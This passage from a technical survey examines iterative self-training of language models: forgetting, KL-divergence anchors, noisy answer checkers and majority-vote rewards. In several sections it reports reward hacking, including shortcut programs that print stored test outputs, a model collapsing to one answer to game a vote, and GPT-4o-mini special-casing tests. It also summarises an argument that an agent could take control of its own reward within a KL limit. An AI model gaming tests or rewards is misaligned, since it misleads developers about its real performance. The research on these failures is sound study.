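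Drawing more samples for hard problems would be a simpler way to rebalance the training data. According to *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024), the model often fails repeatedly on these problems, so the extra sampling uses a lot of compute and yields few correct solutions. The paper proposes helping the model, for example by giving it the first steps of a known solution after several failed attempts.

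HSIR's repairs can add more solutions that are right for the wrong reason. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the correct option is D, a class of drugs called xanthine oxidase inhibitors. The model writes as if option C were allopurinol, a drug in that class, and adds that if the options don't include allopurinol, "then perhaps the answer is D." It then chooses C. HSIR cuts everything after the remark about D, and the repaired solution becomes a training example. Long reasoning that considers every option will often mention the right one somewhere, which may be partly why nearly 70 percent of the questions with no correct solution had at least one attempt that HSIR could cut this way. Accuracy on new questions still rose, so the recycled solutions did more good than harm.

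The same study found a larger decline outside the training task. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school mathematics with a form of direct preference optimization that starts each round from the previous round's model. Accuracy on that task stayed between 91 and 92 percent for three rounds, while accuracy on MedQA fell from 52.6 to 48.4 and then 41.3 percent. With HSIR's data selection, MedQA accuracy stayed above 53 percent. Some of the drop may be due to formatting errors rather than lost medical knowledge, because the evaluation counted any response without a readable answer as wrong.

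### Removing noise and forgetting signal

*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyzes a much simpler loop and explains exactly why early rounds help and later ones hurt in it. A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of p features. The first model fits n examples with noisy labels, where n is smaller than p. In each later round, the current model labels n new inputs, and a new model fits those labels from scratch.

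When there are fewer examples (n) than features (p), many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest norm. Each round therefore loses any part of the old weights that is orthogonal to all the new inputs. Noise from the first labels is spread over all directions in feature space, so each round keeps, on average, only a fraction n/p of the noise's squared norm.

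The true signal can last longer. Suppose it lies along one direction in which the inputs have s times as much variance as in any other. Almost any sample of inputs then reveals that direction well, and each fit keeps a fraction s/(s + τ) of the signal, where τ = p/n − 1. After t rounds of retraining, the error from forgotten signal is

r² s · (1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))²,

where r is the size of the true weight. This error grows with every round, while the error from noise shrinks toward zero. For p = 2n, s = 25, r = 1 and a label noise variance of 1, the formulas give:

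| Rounds of retraining | Error from forgotten signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.18 |

The noise column includes a small error that each new random choice of inputs adds. The total error follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest after round 2. By round 5, the model is worse than at the start. With four times as much label noise, there is more noise to remove, so the best stopping point moves to round 3.

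The error curve is U-shaped only when directions differ in strength. If s = 1, signal and noise fade at the same rate, and the total error only falls or only rises. With several signals, the weakest disappear first. In the example above, a direction with s = 25 keeps 82 percent of its weight after five fits, while one with s = 2 keeps 13 percent.

Wu, Yang and Sun found the same curve with a neural network that classifies small photographs. They corrupted 40 percent of the initial labels, then trained a new network in each round on fresh images labeled by the previous network. Test error fell from 47.7 to 43.6 percent by round 2, then rose to 45.0 percent. With 80 percent of the labels corrupted, it fell throughout the four rounds. They also derived a way to estimate each round's error from the original noisy examples, which lets a developer stop near the minimum. For problems with known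 answers, a developer can more simply hold out some of the problems and stop when accuracy on them no longer improves.

The theory omits several features of self-imitation:

- It has no filter, so no new information enters after the first fit. An answer checker supplies some in every round.
- The inputs are new each time. If the linear model reused its original inputs, the second fit would reproduce the first exactly, and nothing would change afterward. The theory therefore can't explain overfitting that comes from reusing problems.
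- Labels are noisy only at the start, whereas a language model samples its solutions at random in every round.
- Each new model starts from nothing. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so abilities that the new data doesn't exercise need not fade to zero.

Wu, Yang and Sun name the first two as necessary extensions. For now, the theory shows that a U-shaped curve can arise without memorization, but it does not show that this happened in ReST-EM.

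### How the filter changes the amount of data

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, include the filter. If a model with accuracy x attempts n questions once each, about n·x solutions survive. Leaving out a small correction, the theory guarantees with high probability that the next model's accuracy is at least

1 − γ − A/√(n·x).

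Here γ is the share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average, and A is larger when training can produce more possible models. When the model is more accurate, more of its solutions pass the filter, which makes the next fit more reliable.

With γ = 0.05 and A/√n = 0.2, for example, a model that starts at 30 percent accuracy is guaranteed to reach at least 58, 69 and 71 percent over three rounds, after which the guarantee levels off. If it starts at 4 percent, too few solutions survive filtering to guarantee anything. If it starts at 90 percent, the formula guarantees only 74 percent, so it doesn't rule out a decline. These figures are lower limits, not forecasts, but they suggest that the method works best on problems of moderate difficulty.

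The experiments broadly agree. This table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics, in percent, with the number of surviving solutions estimated from the starting accuracy:

| Model | Questions per round | Solutions kept in round 1 | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 600 | about 165 | 27.5 | 21.6 | 22.3 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,200 | about 330 | 27.5 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 28.1 |
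| Qwen3-8B | 2,400 | about 660 | 27.5 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,400 | about 145 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,400 | about 70 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The starting scores are surprisingly low, given that Zhong and colleagues measured 87 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B after it was trained on long reasoning. The models here probably wrote little reasoning before answering.

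With 600 questions, Qwen3-8B lost six points in the first round and then partly recovered, so a shortage of data did not produce the delayed decline seen on APPS. The two Llama models rose and then fell, but the changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. On a set of easy problems, Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9 percent at the start to 96.7 percent at the end.

Liu and colleagues kept the first correct solution to each of the 2,400 questions. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question instead of one also raised Qwen3-8B's final accuracy, from 30.7 to 32.9 percent, but going from 600 to 2,400 questions had raised it by seven points. If a model's held-out accuracy has stalled, new problems may therefore help more than further samples on the old ones.

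## What keeps the model near its starting distribution, and how that hold weakens

Developers use several anchors to limit how far filtering moves a model from p_0. Each anchor protects something different, and some weaken over successive rounds of retraining.

| Anchor | What it holds in place | For how many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Few gradient steps | All behavior, loosely | One, if training continues from the last model |
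| The model's own samples | The balance among passing outputs | Any number with an exact pass-or-fail filter, none with a noisy one |
| Restarting from the original weights | Mainly behavior outside the task | Any number |
| Original data in every training set | Whatever that data covers | Any number |
| KL penalty against p_0 | Outputs that p_0 makes very unlikely stay unlikely | Any number |
| KL penalty against the last model | The size of one step | One |

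### Few gradient steps

Each gradient step changes the weights only a little, so a short training run can't take the model far. This protects even abilities that the filter never tests. But the limit applies to each run separately, so if every round trains for 100 steps starting from the previous round's model, the model is 500 steps from its start after five rounds.

A single run can also move a model far from its starting distribution. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports experiments in which most fine-tuning runs stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 nats per token from their starting model, and overfitting began at about that distance. Over a 300-token answer, 0.3 nats per token adds up to 90 nats. By comparison, if one in ten of a model's answers passes the filter, matching the filtered distribution exactly would move the model only 2.3 nats over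 the whole answer.

Much of this extra movement may be unnecessary for the performance gains. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) collected answers to 1,000 prompts from two small reasoning models and kept training the models on that fixed batch. Developers usually take about four steps per batch, but the models needed dozens to get the full benefit. With still more steps, the token probabilities drifted far from their original values and performance leveled off. Tightening the KL limit lowered the best score. The team then used the heavily trained model to teach the starting model, while limiting how far the student could move. The student matched or beat the teacher with a much smaller KL divergence.

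### Training on the model's own samples

With exact pass-or-fail filtering, a model that trains on its own outputs moves no further from p_0 than it must for its outputs to pass. *RL's Razor* gives evidence that this partly holds in real training.

The team trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some copies learned to imitate answers from an outside source, such as solutions by stronger models. Others were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The team tested all of them on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning copies kept nearly all their earlier abilities as they improved on the new task, while the imitating copies lost a good deal, especially after mathematics training.

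Unlike imitation, GRPO trains on the model's own outputs and lowers the probability of failures. To separate the effects of these two differences, the team tested a version that ignores failures, which amounts to self-imitation with fresh samples at every step. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that trains on both good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as ordinary imitation. The source of the samples therefore affected forgetting more than the use of failures did.

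A theorem in the paper offers an explanation for why the model stays near its starting distribution. With a pass-or-fail reward, reinforcement learning alternates between filtering outputs and fitting the model to those that pass. Of the models the network can represent whose outputs always pass, it converges to the one closest to the starting model. The proof requires a family of models with a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack. It also requires a deterministic filter, because a noisy one keeps shifting the model every round.

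The team also found that KL(p_0‖p), measured on the new task, predicted forgetting on other tasks. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71 percent in the language models. Measures of weight change explained at most 58 percent in the toy task. The theorem concerns the opposite direction, KL(p‖p_0), which explained 93 percent in the toy task.

### Later tests of the explanation

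Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested a case much closer to one round of self-imitation. They drew five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on them for two epochs (complete passes through the data). The table shows the average number of points the models lost on tasks outside their training. The last column gives KL(p_0‖p) after training on general knowledge.

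| Model | Training data or method | Loss after instruction training | Loss after general knowledge training | Loss after arithmetic training | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Own correct answers | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | A larger model's answers | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
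| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | A larger model's answers | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

A single batch of the model's own answers was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. One likely reason is that repeated training on a fixed batch fits those particular answers rather than the distribution they came from. When the team generated a new batch at the start of every epoch, the model forgot little or nothing and still reached at least comparable accuracy on the training task. Several short rounds, each on new answers, can keep a model closer to its starting distribution than one long run on a fixed batch.

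In these experiments, GRPO caused similarly little forgetting with or without an explicit KL penalty, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following.

The results also weaken the link between KL divergence and forgetting, because the correlation across all runs was only 0.52. After general knowledge training, for example, both models moved further from their starting distributions when they imitated the larger model, yet forgot less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier abilities than one trained by imitation, despite a larger KL divergence.

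Another objection concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised training causes far less forgetting when developers choose its settings to retain existing abilities as well as teach new ones. It cites evidence that smaller learning rates preserve general abilities while achieving comparable performance on the new task. Chen, Razin and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times smaller, which reduced forgetting, but the model learned less of the new task, even with ten epochs. The dispute remains open, partly because the language-model comparison in *RL's Razor* included no supervised learning rate below 0.00001.

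Two theoretical papers suggest why training on correct examples can still harm a model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyzes a simple classifier trained on examples that are all correct but also reflect an arbitrary stylistic preference. Fitting the style shifts the classifier's boundary between right and wrong answers, including on earlier tasks. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that reinforcement learning strengthens every valid strategy the starting model has, whereas supervised training keeps only those that appear in the examples. Self-imitation on a small batch can also lose valid strategies that are missing from the batch.

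Even fresh samples don't help much if the training targets favor something other than success. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. They compared GRPO with Hübotter's self-distillation, in which a teacher with extra information scores every token. With a frozen teacher, self-distillation raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 32.7 to 56.4 percent in the first stage, but the score was back down to 34.4 percent by the end of training. Accuracy on tool use fell from 48.9 percent before any training to 9.9 percent at the end. The model trained with GRPO improved more slowly in the first two stages but finished above the starting model in every category.

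The paper's theorem compares the teacher's target with the distribution closest to p_0 that has the same success rate. That distribution raises the probability of all passing answers by one factor and lowers the probability of all failing answers by another. If the teacher also makes certain wordings or formats more likely, it moves the student further from p_0 than that success rate requires.

### Restarting the weights does not restart the data

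Damage to abilities outside the task can accumulate if each round continues training the previous round's model. Restarting each round from the original model limits the final model's side effects to those of a single run.

Restarting does much less to limit drift on the task itself, because the training data for round 5 still comes from p_4. The data can also carry habits beyond the task. If p_4 opens every solution with the same phrase, the restarted model learns that phrase.

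Restarting does slow the shift if each run fits its data imperfectly. Suppose a run covers only a fraction f of the gap, in log odds, between its starting weights and its data. In the earlier customer-complaint example, each exact round multiplies the odds of a refund over an explanation by 1.5. A model that continues from the last weights multiplies them by 1.5^f every round, without limit. With restarts, the total factor after k rounds is

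1.5^(f + f² + … + f^k),

which levels off at 1.5^(f/(1−f)) when f is below 1. Refunds begin 29 times rarer than explanations, so they overtake them as follows:

| Share of the gap each run covers | Continuing from the last model | Restarting each round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Round 9 | Round 9 |
| 90% | Round 10 | Round 25 |
| 80% | Round 11 | Never |

The protection depends entirely on the imperfect fit. A developer who trains long enough to learn the task well gives most of it up.

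### Mixing in original data

Adding original data limits the shift even when the fit is perfect. Suppose a fraction 1/(1+λ) of every training set comes from p_0 and the rest consists of selected outputs, so that λ is the ratio of selected to original data. An exact fit to this mixture gives every output at least 1/(1+λ) of its original probability. The ratio p_0(x)/p_k(x) therefore never exceeds 1+λ, and

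KL(p_0‖p_k) ≤ ln(1+λ).

The limit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats if half the data is original, 2.3 nats if 10 percent is, and 4.6 nats if 1 percent is. This limit holds for any filter and any number of rounds.

In the customer-complaint example, the shares eventually settle at these values:

| Original data in each training set | Apology | Explanation | Refund | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
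| 20% | 31% | 17% | 51% | 72% |
| 50% | 65% | 32% | 2.9% | 54% |

Refund replies nearly stop spreading when original data makes up half of the training mixture, but they still spread when it makes up a fifth. Filtering multiplies a rare reply's share by its pass probability divided by the average pass rate, while adding original data reduces the fraction of the mixture that comes from filtered outputs. Near the start, filtering multiplies the share of refund replies by about 0.9/0.54 ≈ 1.7, so original data must make up roughly 40 percent of the mixture to cancel this growth.

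The same anchor also limits improvement. If p_0 succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts and half of every training set is unfiltered output from p_0, an exactly fitted model still fails on at least 45 percent of its attempts. Developers can avoid this by mixing in human solutions or text from other tasks instead, but the bound then applies to that data's distribution rather than to p_0.

The bound also covers only one direction of KL divergence. It ensures that the model keeps its original outputs, but it allows a rare output to become common. Suppose half the data is original and the selected half consists entirely of an output that p_0 produces once in a million samples. KL(p_0‖p_k) is about 0.69 nats, but KL(p_k‖p_0) is about 6.2.

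Ferbach and colleagues bound this second direction for their K-choice model. If λ is less than 1/(K−1), then after any number of rounds

KL(p_k‖p_0) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K−1)).

This is because one choice can multiply an output's probability by at most K. If no output currently exceeds M times its original probability, then after the next round none can exceed (1 + λKM)/(1+λ) times its original probability. When M = 1/(1 − λ(K−1)), this limit equals M, so no output can ever exceed M times its original probability.

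The condition means that selected outputs must make up less than 1/K of the training data. For example, with four candidates per choice, the bound is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats when selected outputs make up 20 percent of the data, and the theorem gives no bound at 25 percent or more.

A companion theorem shows that the model still improves. After any number of rounds, the average of e^r exceeds its original value by at least

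[λ/(1+λ)³] · [(K−1)/K] · Var_0(e^r) / e^{r*},

where Var_0 is the variance under p_0 and r* is the highest reward. This guaranteed gain is largest at λ = 1/2, when a third of the data is selected. The team used that value when it mixed real photographs into the CIFAR-10 loop, and the average reward rose and then leveled off.

They also proved that, without any selection, a model trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data returns exponentially fast to the best achievable fit to the real data if it starts near that fit, the fit is close enough to the real distribution, and λ isn't too large. An earlier proof had allowed at most one third synthetic data, but theirs allows any share if the best fit is good enough.

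### A KL penalty that moves with the model

An explicit penalty is the most direct anchor, but its long-run effect depends on which model it refers to. Suppose round k maximizes

E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p‖p_{k−1}),

so that the penalty compares the new model with the previous one. By the formula for the regularized optimum, p_k is proportional to p_{k−1}(x) · exp(r(x)/β). The previous model was itself proportional to p_{k−2}(x) · exp(r(x)/β), and so on back to the start, which gives

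p_k(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(k · r(x)/β).

One round with a penalty of β/k against p_0 would produce the same model, so after ten rounds the effective penalty against p_0 is only β/10.

The distance from the start grows faster still. Let η = k/β be the total tilt, and let p_η be the model proportional to p_0(x) · exp(η · r(x)). Then

KL(p_η‖p_0) = η · E_η[r] − ln E_0[e^{ηr}],

and its derivative with respect to η is η · Var_η(r), where Var_η(r) is the variance of the reward under p_η. If this variance stays close to a constant σ², integrating gives

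KL(p_k‖p_0) ≈ k² · σ²/(2β²).

Each round on its own adds a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), but k rounds in the same direction add up to k² times that. This is because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance for small changes, and k equal steps in the same direction end k step lengths away. Ten rounds of 0.01 nats each therefore take the model about 1 nat from p_0. If every round used a reward unrelated to the others, the total would be only about 0.1 nats.

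The k² rule is exact when rewards under p_0 follow a bell curve. For a pass-or-fail reward, it is only approximate because the variance changes from round to round. With a starting pass rate of 10 percent and β = 2, the first round moves the model 0.015 nats from p_0, and ten rounds move it 1.96 nats, more than the 1.5 that the rule predicts. Later rounds add little because the distance can't exceed −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 nats.

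A penalty for diverging from p_0 itself does not weaken over rounds. Every round has the same optimum, so once the model reaches it, further rounds change nothing. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal model is at most 1/β nats from p_0, because beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. This limit can be loose. It is 20 nats at β = 0.05, the value Chen, Razin and colleagues used.

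Some developers drop the KL penalty, and others deliberately move its reference because a fixed one can stall training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) observed that the penalty increasingly dominated the training objective in long runs, so updates kept shrinking. The paper periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to its best validation score and then tested ways to continue training. A penalty against the base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, so the paper used the best checkpoint as the reference. A very strong penalty against that checkpoint stopped the model from learning.

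Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, always uses the model that generated the training data as the reference, to keep training stable when the data comes from a slightly outdated copy of the model being trained. Developers then don't need a separate reference model, but nothing in the objective ties the model to p_0.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares moving the reference model with keeping the original one while lowering the penalty to β/i in iteration i. Both methods have the same optimum if every iteration converges, but their results can differ in practice. The paper favors moving the reference because this keeps the model near outputs on which the reward model has been reliable, whereas a weaker penalty against the original model lets it move away from those outputs.

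### A fixed KL limit to an imperfect predictor

Even a fixed limit may restrain a capable model less than it appears to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider an agent that maximizes reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of a base model that has learned to predict the actions of trusted people. The developers want the agent to stay close to how those people would act, but they can only measure its distance from the base model.

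These distances can differ enormously. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives that action a probability of one in a thousand because it can't rule it out. An agent that copies the predictor exactly is at zero distance from the predictor but at infinite distance from the people.

The main argument concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps.

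1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted the people well so far. Construct a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The two hypotheses agree on all past data, so no amount of that data can favor the first over the second.
3. The second program is longer only by the code that describes the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If this takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.
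4. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow the high-reward plan at a total cost of at most Δ bits of KL divergence, however long it continues.

If Δ were 20, for example, the plan would add about 14 nats of divergence from the starting distribution, and only once. The plan might be one that no person would carry out, such as taking control of the agent's own reward.

More training data does very little to make a given KL limit safe. It makes more events familiar, so the simplest new event needs a longer description. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

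The team also ran an experiment in which an agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a sentiment score for each student reply, so a kind and helpful teacher might have done well. Mixtral was also the base model, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Because empty turns are short, the agent could also fit more rewards into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the agent learned to say nothing only part of the time. GPT-3.5 chose the base model's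 teaching over the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons, and over the 10-nat agent's in 85 percent.

A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations, since e^10 ≈ 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behavior than from the base model's imitation of it. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations, even though the same budget meant less KL divergence per token, so the team advises developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

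Repeated filtering can cover such distances, since eight exact rounds of best-of-4 move a model about 10 nats by the formula for best-of-N selection. Finite sampling offers some protection, because 32 samples for one prompt will almost never include a behavior with a probability of one in 22,000. But Singh and colleagues drew 240,000 mathematics solutions per round. If a behavior had that probability on every prompt, about 11 examples would appear among them, and any that passed the filter could enter the training data.

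No computer can run the theorem's idealized predictor, and Mixtral only loosely resembles it. The experiment supports the part of the argument that says an agent can push a predictor into a simple pattern and keep it there with little penalty. It does not test whether the highest-reward plans are usually simple, which the theorem also requires. The harm in this experiment was a rude teacher, and the team agrees that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

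The proposed remedy is a more cautious base model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and use the remaining probability to ask a person for help. With high probability, a limit on KL divergence from this model is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trusted people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and an agent constrained by one would sometimes have to stop and wait for an answer.

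## How rounds amplify the filter's mistakes

Every round of retraining applies the noisy filter again, so its mistakes can do more damage each time, even if the filter never changes.

### A shortcut that always passes

Suppose a model writes programs, and one in a thousand takes a shortcut by immediately printing stored copies of the expected test results. These programs always pass, but the overloaded server running the tests randomly stops half of the other programs before they finish. After k exact rounds, an output's probability is proportional to its original probability times s^k, where s is its chance of passing. Shortcuts pass twice as often as other programs, so their odds double every round. The odds start at 1 to 999 and reach 1,024 to 999 after ten rounds, when about half of all programs take the shortcut.

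Now suppose the server is reliable, but half of the honest programs always fail because they are too slow, while the other half always pass. Honest programs still pass 50 percent of the time on average. But the first round removes the slow programs, and everything that remains always passes, so the shortcut's share doubles once and then stops growing.

| Rounds | Shortcut's share if honest programs fail at random | Shortcut's share if the same ones always fail |
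|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 97% | 0.2% |

A developer therefore can't use the filter's average error rate to predict how far a shortcut will spread. The spread depends more on whether some honest outputs pass as reliably as the shortcut does. If 1 percent of the honest programs are fast enough to finish even on the overloaded server, they start out and remain ten times as common as the shortcut, so the shortcut's share never rises above about 9 percent.

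Running the tests several times can help or hurt, depending on the rule for combining the results. If a program needs to pass only one of five runs, an honest program passes 97 percent of the time, and the shortcut's share is only 0.14 percent after ten rounds. If it must pass all five, an honest program passes 3 percent of the time, and the shortcut reaches half of all outputs after two rounds. Requiring a majority of the five changes nothing here, because an honest program still passes half the time. If noise can also make a wrong program pass, requiring only one pass gives that program five chances to pass by luck.

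### When average error rates mislead

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable answer checkers, describes a checker by two error rates. The false positive rate ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false negative rate ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that fail. Their combined effect is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which equals the pass rate of correct answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. In a theoretical model of reinforcement learning, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. Exact filtering has the same threshold. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by (1 − ρ⁻)/ρ⁺, which is above 1 exactly when J is positive.

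However, ρ⁺ is an average over the current model's wrong answers, and filtering changes which wrong answers the model gives. Suppose 60 percent of a model's programs are correct and pass the filter half the time, 39.9 percent contain ordinary errors and pass 5 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent are shortcuts that always pass.

| Rounds | Correct | Ordinary errors | Shortcuts | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
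| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 32% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 93.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% | 47% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 50% | −0.03 |
| 5 | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% | 53% | −0.50 |
| 10 | 37% | 0% | 63% | 82% | −0.50 |

The filter makes the model nearly perfect in two rounds. By then it has removed most of the errors it can detect, so half of the remaining wrong programs are shortcuts, and J has turned negative. After that, accuracy falls while the pass rate keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the pass rate has no reason to stop.

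*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports somewhat reassuring results from training three model families by reinforcement learning with real test suites. The tests were weak and let some buggy programs through, but on average they still separated correct programs from incorrect ones. During training, the share of buggy programs that passed drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two, including in a run twice as long.

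If the tests are deterministic, exact filtering would also produce a flat share, because a program with a bug they miss passes as reliably as a correct one. However, the averages did not show that close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

### When the model votes on its own answers

A filter that relies on the model's own judgment changes as the model changes. One common version samples many answers to a problem and accepts the most frequent one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, one wrong answer 35 percent of the time, and scattered answers otherwise. With enough samples, the right answer always wins the vote, and a single exact round of retraining makes the model always correct on that problem. If the two percentages were swapped, the model would always be wrong,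 and every later vote would be unanimous for the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which the probability of the initially most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is right.

By this reasoning, voting should raise a model's accuracy to that of its first majority vote and then stop. In practice, long training runs can do much worse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the vote as the reward in reinforcement learning. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer, and 0 otherwise. The team then updated the model once and drew new solutions. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 served as a weak anchor.

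The team trained separate models on three problem sets and tested them on other competition problems. With all three sets, peak accuracy was about double the starting model's. Voting worked about as well as training with the true answers on two of the sets, which contained 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from AIME (a US high-school competition). On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to collapse.

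As accuracy began to fall, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1. This earned the maximum reward because every answer matched the majority vote.

A model could earn the same reward by settling on a separate answer to each problem. The model did this when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on only the 30 problems of a single competition, and its accuracy stayed high. They suspect that a large training set pushes the model toward one simple rule because new problems keep arriving. Hard problems may make such a rule easier to adopt, since votes on them are scattered. If two of the 32 solutions give the answer 1 and the other 30 all differ from one another, 1 becomes the accepted answer.

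A second model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but remained stable on MATH. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found fewer gains, with voting improving only models specialized for mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed toward a single output after 500 steps.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on DAPO:

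- **Stopping early.** They held out 1 percent of the problems, with their true answers, and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step.
- **Fixing the votes.** The starting model voted once on every problem, and training used those answers throughout. This kept training stable, with gains comparable to those from fresh votes.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse for three passes through the data. The reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left the model little to gain from further agreement. The team notes that longer training might still cause a collapse.

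These results come from continuous reinforcement learning, which makes hundreds of small updates, takes a new vote before each one, and makes losing answers less likely. Filtered imitation takes a few large steps and only copies winning answers, so a handful of rounds may never reach the point where every answer is 1. The same feedback still occurs, because a wrong answer that wins the first vote will win the next one more easily. In Subramaniam and colleagues' single-model baseline, which imitated majority answers, accuracy peaked after one round. Keeping the first round's votes should help filtered imitation too, since it turns the vote into an ordinary pass-or-fail filter whose only errors are those of the first vote.

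### Traits that pass through a clean filter

Even a filter that catches every bad output can leave a model more inclined to produce them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) demonstrates this in a single round. The experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the experimenters counted as a hack. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it hacked in 28 percent of its solutions.

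The experimenters used a language model judge and then a manual check to discard every hack, leaving 146 honest solutions with their reasoning. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked more often than the original. When they left the prompt in the training examples, hacking decreased.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. A hypothetical example shows how this reasoning can survive a perfect filter. Suppose the model hacks 60 percent of the time when it reasons about the tests and 5 percent of the time when it doesn't. It normally reasons about the tests in 20 percent of its attempts, but the encouraging prompt raises this to 60 percent. After the filter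 removes all the hacks, 39 percent of the remaining attempts still contain such reasoning. A model that imitates them without the prompt will reason about the tests roughly twice as often as before. Training on honest code tends to reduce hacking, but in GPT-4o-mini the reasoning had the stronger effect.

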